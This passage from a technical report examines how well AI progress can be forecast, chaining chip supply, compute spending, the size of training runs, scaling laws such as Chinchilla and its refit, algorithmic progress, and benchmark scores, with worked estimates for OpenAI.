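Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. From each date, they fitted the drift to the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, then compared the 6,391 forecasts with what happened. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because a shock tends to be followed by another in the same direction. With a correction for this, the formula matched the errors at almost every horizon.

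The correction raises the margin of error for transistor costs to a factor of 2.2 at five years and 3.3 at ten. Since these costs should fall about 12-fold in five years, an error of 2.2 times means reaching a given cost a year and a half early or late. This is accurate compared with the rest of the chain, and better than some expert forecasts, such as those of nuclear power costs in the United States, which were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

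The test makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the middle of the record could not have known which ones to drop. Progress also tended to be somewhat slower than forecast when the forecasts looked more than 11 years ahead.

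Technologies that improved faster were also noisier, with the typical shock growing roughly in proportion to the yearly improvement. AI chips should therefore be harder to forecast than most products in the sample. Their record is also short, since Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar rises 49 per cent a year covers only the period from 2023, which gives about three yearly changes. At m = 3 the expected squared error in the formula is infinite, so a forecaster has to rely on the record of older chips for any confidence in the forecast.

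Checking a forecast based on time against an experience curve, which forecasts from cumulative output, doesn't help much. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Chips, electricity and money

Industrial laws of this kind predict what a chip costs, but the number of chips also depends on how much people spend, and no law with a comparable record predicts spending. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises an Epoch AI estimate from January that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.7 to 4.1. In October, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly chip sales had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is below the January interval.

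The two figures measure different things, and the January figure includes 2023, when the computing power added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI also sees signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A forecaster could defend either rate, but over four years, 3.3-fold annual growth multiplies capacity by 119 and 2.5-fold growth by 39, a roughly threefold difference.

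The lower rate agrees with the spending data. The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Multiplying that growth factor of 1.7 by 1.49 for better chips gives a factor of about 2.5 a year. More than half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from spending.

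How long spending can grow at this rate is unclear. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or slow their spending.

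Lenders have so far been willing to finance large computing projects. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure in November 2025, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, yet Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. By October 2026 Anthropic had commitments of roughly $800 billion for compute, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). These commitments show what the company intends to buy, but not when the chips will be running.

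The companies' projections suggest that growth in compute spending will slow. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a projection of $121 billion by 2028. If that is a yearly total, spending would grow about 1.6-fold a year from 2026 to 2028, down from threefold in 2026.

Power forecasts are just as wide. OpenAI's data centre capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI, forecasts that the largest single training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The low end of that range is about twice OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

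### The 2024 study of limits

Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* in 2024. The report examined four things that could stop this growth: electricity, chip manufacturing, data, and the delays that arise when many chips have to exchange results. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, which is roughly the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The Decoder noted that power and chips were the tightest limits.

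Construction has since gone about as fast as the study required. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. It rose from the equivalent of about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips to roughly 700,000 by mid-2026.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Fourfold growth a year would have multiplied it by 32. Some runs were larger, such as Meta's for Llama 4 Behemoth, but the resulting models weren't clearly better than their rivals. The trend in compute for the largest run had diverged from the trend for the best model's run, and forecasters who care about capability need the second.

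If the largest run at the end of 2026 is about 10²⁷ FLOP, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 requires 3.8-fold growth each year. With chip supply growing 2.5-fold a year, the largest run would need about five times its current share of the world's chips. This is possible, but a feasibility study isn't meant to predict whether any company would choose to do it. Epoch AI's later *AI in 2030* again found continued growth feasible, and listed regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in investor sentiment as the most likely reasons for falling short.

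### From the world's chips to one company's

OpenAI is the best worked example because it has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips worldwide by the end of 2025. New chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if the delay was three months, and about 12 million if it was six. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 per cent, which gives OpenAI between 1.2 and 2.4 million H100-equivalents.

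Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gets a slightly narrower range by starting from the 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes OpenAI's new chips match the mix Nvidia was selling and divides the power by what each type of chip draws. Its simulation allows for rounding, for the delay between sale and use, and for a 10 per cent chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads. The median is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

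A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The agreement is reassuring, although the same two methods agreed less closely for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

Other companies' computing capacity is harder to estimate. Google DeepMind could have had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The range is wide because Google divides its chips among research, cloud customers and products such as advertising. OpenAI estimated in an investor memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42 per cent of OpenAI's.

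Between July and September 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing came to almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, $40 billion a year pays for between 1.5 and 3 million H100s running continuously. This price range adds a factor of two in uncertainty to any forecast that starts from dollars, and rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026.

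### How little goes to the final run

AI companies divide their chips between research and inference, which means running finished models for customers. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and $1.8 billion on inference, so research took 74 per cent of the total. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending gives Anthropic's 2025 figures as $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion, so research took 60 per cent. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives an estimate of 44 per cent for inference's share of OpenAI's compute, which leaves 56 per cent for research.

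AI companies use most of their research compute to run experiments, produce synthetic training data and train models they decide not to release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

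Final training runs took an estimated 9.6 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. These figures compare each company's spending with the cost of the final runs for models it released about three months later. The costs were estimated from the runs' FLOP, the speed of the chips and the price of renting them.

Denain and Wu treat shared errors properly. In each of 50,000 simulated cases, they drew one rental price and one level of chip efficiency and applied them to every model, because both depend mostly on the market and the period.

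The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose estimated training cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12 per cent. That is a lower bound, because the research that went into those models could not be removed as well.

Three companies are too few to show whether companies that follow the leaders put a larger share of their compute into final training runs. Followers might do so because they need fewer experiments. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. A forecaster estimating next year's share at a leading company has, in effect, one observation, from 2024.

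### One run, worked through

The last factor is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Utilisation may be higher on OpenAI's chips. It is lower for reinforcement learning, rarely above 20 per cent on their assumptions, because much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model.

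The table estimates the largest training run OpenAI could have been expected to make with the chips it had at the end of 2025, if it used them for a year and kept its usual habits. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit arithmetic, but the table uses the speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is more common in training. That speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per H100.

| Factor | Middle figure | Range | High ÷ low | Result so far |
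|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips, running for a year | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.8 | 5.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP at peak speed |
| Share for research | 65% | 56–74% | 1.3 | 3.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Share of research for final runs | 12% | 9.6–22.6% | 2.4 | 4.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Share of final runs for the largest one | 70% | 50–100% | 2.0 | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Utilisation | 23% | 15–35% | 2.3 | 6.8 × 10²⁶ |

The share that goes to the largest run is an assumption. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of what OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024, but the company might train two large models instead of one in another year.

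The run would be 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if every factor took its lowest value and 4 × 10²⁷ if every factor took its highest, a 25-fold spread. But the factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent and their ranges are comparable, the estimate narrows to between about 3 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁷, or a factor of 2.1 either way.

Only about 14 per cent of the variance in this estimate comes from uncertainty about the number of chips. Another 56 per cent comes from the three decisions about how to use them, and the rest comes from utilisation. A better chip forecast would therefore hardly narrow the estimate.

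The table doesn't include the length of the run because the shares are of a whole year's compute. For the same total compute, a shorter run needs more chips. At the middle figures, a 100-day run needs about 350,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the fleet, while a nine-month run needs about 130,000.

The length of a training run matters as much as the other factors for a forecaster who starts from a cluster of known size. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and that source of growth may end after 2027. Developers would then need more chips per run to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

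### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's chip fleet grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, but GPT-5, released that August, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Each new GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and it would have been badly wrong to extend that pattern to GPT-5, which would have put it at about 10²⁷ FLOP.

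Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and other evidence that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the utilisation in the table, the run used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI expected it to have cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which cost about $500 million, and this suggests a figure near the upper end. GPT-5's training compute was lower than GPT-4.5's, but its size is even less certain.

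The main reason was that the methods behind reasoning models made it worthwhile to scale up post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

Epoch AI gives a rough example of the saving. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, the new methods could match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The exact saving varies by benchmark.

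This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but it could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI ran short of time. Scaling up post-training takes many experiments and a supply of good training tasks, and experiments on a larger model are slower and cost more. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and customers had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

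OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company had about 500,000 GPUs (AI chips) at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them and probably more. He thought it would have used around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also needed them for customers and experiments. At 23 per cent utilisation, a three-month run of that size would have needed about 565,000 H100s, more than OpenAI had.

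OpenAI's spending on research compute still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop in total than GPT-4.5. A forecast of total research compute would have got the direction right, but it would have been wrong to assume that the final training run would keep its share of that total.

### Runs in late 2026

In the same article, Epoch AI predicted that the pause would end. Post-training compute was growing so fast, perhaps tenfold every four months, that it would soon match pretraining compute. Further growth would then require larger total runs, so GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

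The prediction held. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The run came about a year and a half after GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's fleet had grown several-fold in between.

The number of GPUs gives only a rough estimate of a training run's FLOP. The chips belong to Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, and each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. If Astra's run lasted between 90 and 165 days at 15 to 35 per cent utilisation, it used between 3 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The table's estimate of 6.8 × 10²⁶ is in the middle of that range, but this is a weak test of the estimate because both calculations use the same utilisation.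 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that 400,000 GPUs would come next.

Outside estimates disagree on whether any training run had passed 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. Grok 4's run, about half that size, was the largest that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, and Josh You had expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the largest runs of 2026 used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was probably among them. It forecasts runs of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, a 15-fold rise in two years. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so forecasters often can't check last year's predictions of run size and correct their methods.

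The meaning of training compute is becoming less clear. A company can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. Two forecasters who agree on the number of chips and hours could therefore give different totals for the smaller model.

### A ceiling or a prediction?

If OpenAI had put its whole end-2025 fleet into one run for 100 days, at 23 per cent utilisation, it would have reached 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is five times the estimate in the table, and a nine-month run would have reached nearly three times as much. OpenAI therefore had enough chips for a much larger run than it was likely to attempt. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data centre could have done more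 than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. No company was using a data centre that way.

The ceiling that chip forecasts set on training runs still helps predict their size, because a company can't put more than all of its chips into one run. A company that stopped making large runs would also probably fall behind if scaling still works, so the share of chips going to the largest run may stay within a limited range while the fleet grows several-fold every year. An error in the estimated share would then be about as large for 2030 as for 2027.

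The error in dates is also smaller than a factor of 2.1 suggests. When training compute grows fourfold a year, an error of that size shifts the forecast date by six to seven months. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the same error would shift the date by almost two years.

So far, leading companies have also grown faster than world supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock grew threefold. Epoch AI calculates that if the two leading companies start with 20 per cent of the stock and keep growing a third faster than the rest, they will double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips within five. Their growth must then slow to match the industry's chip production, unless that speeds up. Epoch AI calculates that to sustain fourfold growth from that point, investment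 would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

*Slowdown After 2028* makes a stronger claim, that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that an increase as large as the one in the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. This assumes that investors will stop increasing their investment, which they have not yet done. Customer demand may also limit training before chip supply does, since demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. Companies could respond by moving chips from research to inference, which would lower the second row of the table.

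Chip forecasts therefore matter most for distant years. A company's plans matter more for its largest run next year, and even a perfect count of its chips would leave most of the uncertainty. But the gap between 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold annual growth in chip supply widens by about a third every year. It matches the factor of 2.1 from everything else in the table after about three years and reaches a factor of four after five.

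## How well does training compute predict loss?

The estimate of OpenAI's largest training run was uncertain by a factor of 2.1 in either direction, but that uncertainty has little effect on the predicted loss. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the best-known scaling law gives a loss of about 1.79, and changing the compute by a factor of 2.1 changes that figure by only about 0.01. This step is the least sensitive to input errors of any in the chain. The remaining errors are relation errors, which are easy to miss because a formula can match every run in the data and still be wrong at a thousand times the compute.

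### The formula and its floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect model of the text would have. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited training text. The researchers fit E and the other four constants to the measured losses. Training compute is about 6 × N × D operations, because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to process and four more to adjust the model.

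The fitted values were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For this model, the formula adds penalties of 0.085 for model size and 0.142 for data to the floor, E, giving a predicted loss of 1.92. The floor makes up 88 per cent of that loss.

Forecasting from compute alone requires assuming that the developer always divides compute between parameters and tokens in the proportion that minimizes loss. The two penalties then shrink together, roughly as C^(−0.15). At 10²⁴ FLOP they add up to 0.207. A hundred times as much compute multiplies their sum by 0.49, giving 0.101, and adding the floor gives the loss of 1.79.

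### How to divide the compute

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had used a formula with no floor in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The whole loss fell as C^(−0.05), although they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. They also advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on model size, so that with ten times the compute, the model would grow about 5.5-fold and the training text 1.8-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, about 3.2-fold each.

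DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about five times as many training tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of benchmarks. According to the fitted formula, a better split of compute between parameters and tokens would have reached Gopher's loss with about a third of its compute.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs to find out why the two groups disagreed. They first reproduced the OpenAI result, in which the best model size grew as C^0.86, and then changed one thing at a time:

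- Counting the computation in the model's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.70.
- Shortening the warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the model learns at a reduced rate, lowered it to 0.60.
- Matching the later slowdown in learning to the length of each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected was the main cause, lowered it only to 0.57.
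- Choosing the training settings separately for each model size, without that slowdown, gave 0.52, close to DeepMind's 0.5.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also attributes the difference between the two laws to how parameters were counted and the small scale of the early runs. Leaving out the last layer understated compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest, and this uneven error changed the slope of the fitted line. An error that grew with task length would change the slope of the time-horizon trend in the same way.

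### What the replication changed

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted DeepMind's formula. DeepMind had not published its data, so they recovered 245 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of its charts. They left out five outliers and got a loss floor of 1.8172, with α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. These constants fit the recovered data much better than DeepMind's.

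Hoffmann and colleagues also reported that the exponent for model size was between 0.454 and 0.455. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and they probably did fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times as wide. One of the DeepMind researchers later explained that a setting had made the fitting program stop too early. It also stopped early each time they refitted resampled data to measure the uncertainty, so the estimates barely moved from their starting point and looked more precise than they were.

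The advice on how to split compute between parameters and training tokens still holds after the refit. The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the faulty constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the advice robust. But a forecaster needs to predict the loss itself, and the two sets of constants give different predictions. The table uses the best split for each set of constants.

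| Training compute | Loss, original constants | Loss, refitted constants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0.00 |
| 10²² FLOP | 2.11 | 2.14 | 0.03 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.90 | 1.96 | 0.06 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.79 | 1.88 | 0.09 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.74 | 1.84 | 0.10 |

DeepMind's main grid of runs covered 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, where the two fitted loss curves nearly coincide. The refit has a higher floor and smaller penalties than the original fit, and in this range the two differences nearly cancel. At larger scales the penalties shrink, but the difference between the floors remains.

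A gap of 0.06 in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. The original constants give a loss of 1.90 at 10²⁴ FLOP, while the refitted constants reach that loss only at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times as much. The refitted constants never give a loss of 1.79, because that is below their floor.

Even the refitted floor has a standard error of 0.03, which is 9 per cent of the reducible loss at 10²² FLOP but almost half of it at 10²⁶. This matters most for forecasts that start from a required loss and calculate the compute needed to reach it. The Direct Approach of Barnett and Besiroglu required a reducible loss of 0.017, which takes about 10³¹ FLOP with the original constants and about 2 × 10²⁹ with the refitted ones. Refitting alone, with no new training runs, cut the estimate by a factor of about 70.

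Leaving the floor out is worse. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas to small models from Pythia, an open family of language models, and predicted the loss of larger ones on a word-prediction test. The average error was 22 per cent without a floor and 6 per cent with one. The same paper fitted formulas to DeepMind's smaller runs and predicted the loss of the larger ones. The average error was 1.34 per cent with the power law and 0.79 per cent with a curve that has an extra bend, so the power law may not be quite the right shape.

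### Good forecasts and ambiguous fits

The strongest evidence for this link is a forecast that researchers registered in advance. Marin, an open research project, trained a family of models called Delphi with one fixed recipe. The team used the smaller models to predict the loss of a 10²³ FLOP run, a 300-fold extrapolation in compute, and was within 0.2 per cent, according to the page for one of those models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. In the Chinchilla formula, an error of that size at 10²³ FLOP corresponds to roughly 10 per cent of the compute, which is a small error for such a long extrapolation. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports similar accuracy for models of particle-physics data, with errors below 1 per cent at up to 113 times the fitted compute.

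However, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) showed in *Ambiguous Fits* that very different curves can fit the same runs. For each of four published collections of runs, including Delphi and Chinchilla, they searched for constants that matched the runs at least as well as the standard fitting procedure did. They then extended the best and worst of these curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection. Some curves that fitted the small Delphi runs just as well would therefore have made very inaccurate predictions.

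The standard procedure caused part of this spread, because its fits were 2 to 180 per cent worse than the best possible ones. But better fitting doesn't always help, since on artificial data that Mlodozeniec and Frei designed to be ambiguous, two fits within 1 per cent of the optimum still differed 75-fold in compute. The range is smaller in terms of loss. With an exponent of −0.15, a 14-fold difference in compute is a 1.5-fold difference in reducible loss, and a 146-fold difference is about 2.1-fold.

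Small errors in the data also matter more as the forecast gets longer. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) traces how a wrong loss at one scale shifts the extrapolated loss, assuming the floor is known. Suppose a researcher trains models at five budgets, each ten times the last, and fits a straight line on logarithmic axes. If the loss at the largest budget is 1 per cent too high, the forecast is 0.8 per cent too high one step beyond that budget and 1.2 per cent too high three steps beyond it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that estimating the floor adds further uncertainty, tied to the uncertainty in the slope.

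Published studies often give too little detail to check for these problems. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found analysis code for only 19. Most of the papers trained no model above a billion parameters, and most did not meaningfully test their scaling law. When Li and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their own training runs, dropping every model above about 100 million parameters greatly changed the predicted best ratio of training data to model size. They found no consensus on how far a scaling law can be extended.

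### Measuring algorithmic progress

A scaling law describes only one way of building models, so forecasters also need the yearly gain from algorithmic progress. To measure it, researchers choose a level of performance, find models from different years that reached it, and compare their training compute. They can also train old and new designs and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss.

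Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The image-recognition study that Cotra started from implies a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, but Cotra assumed only about 1.3-fold. For language models, the usual figure is about threefold a year, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) added up the effects of separate innovations and estimated a 3,360-fold gain over a decade, or about 2.3-fold a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over the decade. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched the capabilities of earlier ones with less compute and found a median gain of about tenfold a year, though it calls the method quite unreliable.

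| Basis of the estimate | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 | 4 |
| Image recognition | 1.7 | 14 |
| Language models, adding up separate innovations | 2.3 | 60 |
| Language models, usual figure | 3 | 240 |
| Matching the capabilities of earlier models | 10 | 100,000 |

The gap between 1.3-fold and threefold a year grows to a factor of 65 after five years, which is as much as training compute gains in 2.6 years at its recent pace of fivefold a year. Two forecasters who agreed about chips and spending but used these two rates would then predict reducible losses that differ by almost a factor of two.

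The variation comes partly from the task, since image classifiers and language models benefit from different ideas, and partly from sparse data over short periods. If two models released a month apart differ fivefold in compute, naively annualizing that difference gives a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 240 million.

Algorithmic progress is also uneven over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the decade's gain, measured in orders of magnitude, to replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from adopting DeepMind's method of dividing compute between model size and training data. Any yearly rate calculated from that record is an average over a couple of large jumps, and the accuracy of a five-year forecast depends on whether another jump happens.

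The gain from a better method also varies with scale, as GATE pointed out. In a hypothetical example, reducible loss falls as C^(−0.10) with an old method and as C^(−0.12) with a new one, and both give the same loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. To match the new method at 10²² FLOP, the old one needs 16 times as much compute, and at 10²⁶ FLOP it needs 100 times as much. The transformer was an improvement of this kind, with a 352-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets. Other improvements shrink with scale. When Porian and colleagues chose better training settings, the loss fell substantially for small models and hardly at all for large ones.

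### From one generation to the next

A developer can refit the formula with small runs before training each large model, as Marin did, but a forecaster in 2026 cannot do this for the methods of 2031. A forecaster who uses effective compute instead assumes that new methods shift the curve sideways without changing its slope or floor, but the transformer changed the slope. The floor depends on the text, so training on more code or fewer web pages changes it. The units can also change. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that some of their constants depend on how the model divides text into tokens and have no fundamental meaning.

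A shortage of text may cause a larger break in the relationship between compute and loss. The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new, but developers who run short of text have to repeat it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a law that allows for repetition. The fit used models with 14 and 30 million parameters, and the law was then used to predict the losses of models with 60 to 600 million, some of which were trained on the same text 64 times. The typical error was about 8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on the runs used for the fit. The paper says that the law transfers cleanly, and it may be good enough for deciding how much more data to collect. But in the refitted Chinchilla formula, going from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP lowers the loss by about 8 per cent, so an error of that size could hide the whole benefit of a hundredfold increase in compute.

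## Does lower loss predict benchmark scores?

A forecaster who knows a future model's loss still has to turn it into scores on particular tests. Researchers call a fitted formula that gives a benchmark score as a function of loss or compute a downstream scaling law. Many forecasters consider this the least reliable step in the forecast. The evidence partly supports them, though loss predicts the average score across many tests much better than the score on any one test.

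### Forecasts that came close

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, set out to chain compute, loss and scores together. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three large collections of text, and measured the share of wrong answers on 17 tasks. The average error rate followed a simple curve:

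error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

L is the loss on ordinary text, and the researchers fitted ε, k and γ to their results. To forecast the score of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, they predicted its loss from its compute, then used the curve to convert that loss into an error rate. Training the model took about 20 times as much compute as any run used for the fit. The predicted average error rate was within 0.05 per cent of the true rate for the version trained on the RedPajama dataset, and within 0.14 and 2.9 per cent for the versions trained on the other two datasets.

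Predictions for single tasks were far worse. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the sensible ending to a short passage, the predicted error rate was off by 26 to 82 per cent, depending on the training text. The average is more accurate partly because errors on different tasks cancel. If 17 independent errors were each about 20 per cent, their average would be off by about 5 per cent, so a miss of 0.05 per cent was also partly luck. The choice of tasks helped too, because Gadre and colleagues kept only those on which some small model had beaten guessing by at least ten points, although they report that adding harder tasks did not invalidate the result.

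In the same experiment, leaving out the largest run behind the curve increased the extrapolation from about 20-fold to about 280-fold, and the error in the predicted average rose from 0.05 to 10.6 per cent. For the previous link, small models had predicted the loss of the same 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.7 per cent over a similar distance. The percentage error was therefore about 15 times as large for the score as for the loss. Some of that gap comes from the units, because the floor makes up most of the loss and so makes any percentage error in it look small.

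Meta used a related method before it trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024. It trained small models using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each and fitted a line relating compute to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the share of questions a model gets right. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly below the finished model's score, even though training that model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest small run.

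Two choices made Meta's task easier. Meta used loss on the benchmark's answers, which is a closer guide to the score than loss on web pages. It also included its older Llama 2 models when it fitted the S-curve, and these covered a part of the curve that the small runs could not reach. Only the first step, predicting loss from compute, was a long extrapolation.

*Predict before you train*, a particle-physics paper whose loss forecasts were accurate to 1 per cent, also tested whether pretraining loss predicts performance on two standard tasks, after further training 141 pretrained models on each. The tasks were to identify particle sprays that came from a top quark and to distinguish sprays that came from quarks from those that came from gluons. Models with more compute had lower pretraining loss, and models with lower loss did better on both tasks. But the models had been pretrained to sort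 particle sprays into 210 classes, so the tests closely resembled the training. The paper cautions that its result does not show that loss predicts performance on arbitrary new physics questions.

### The same loss from different text

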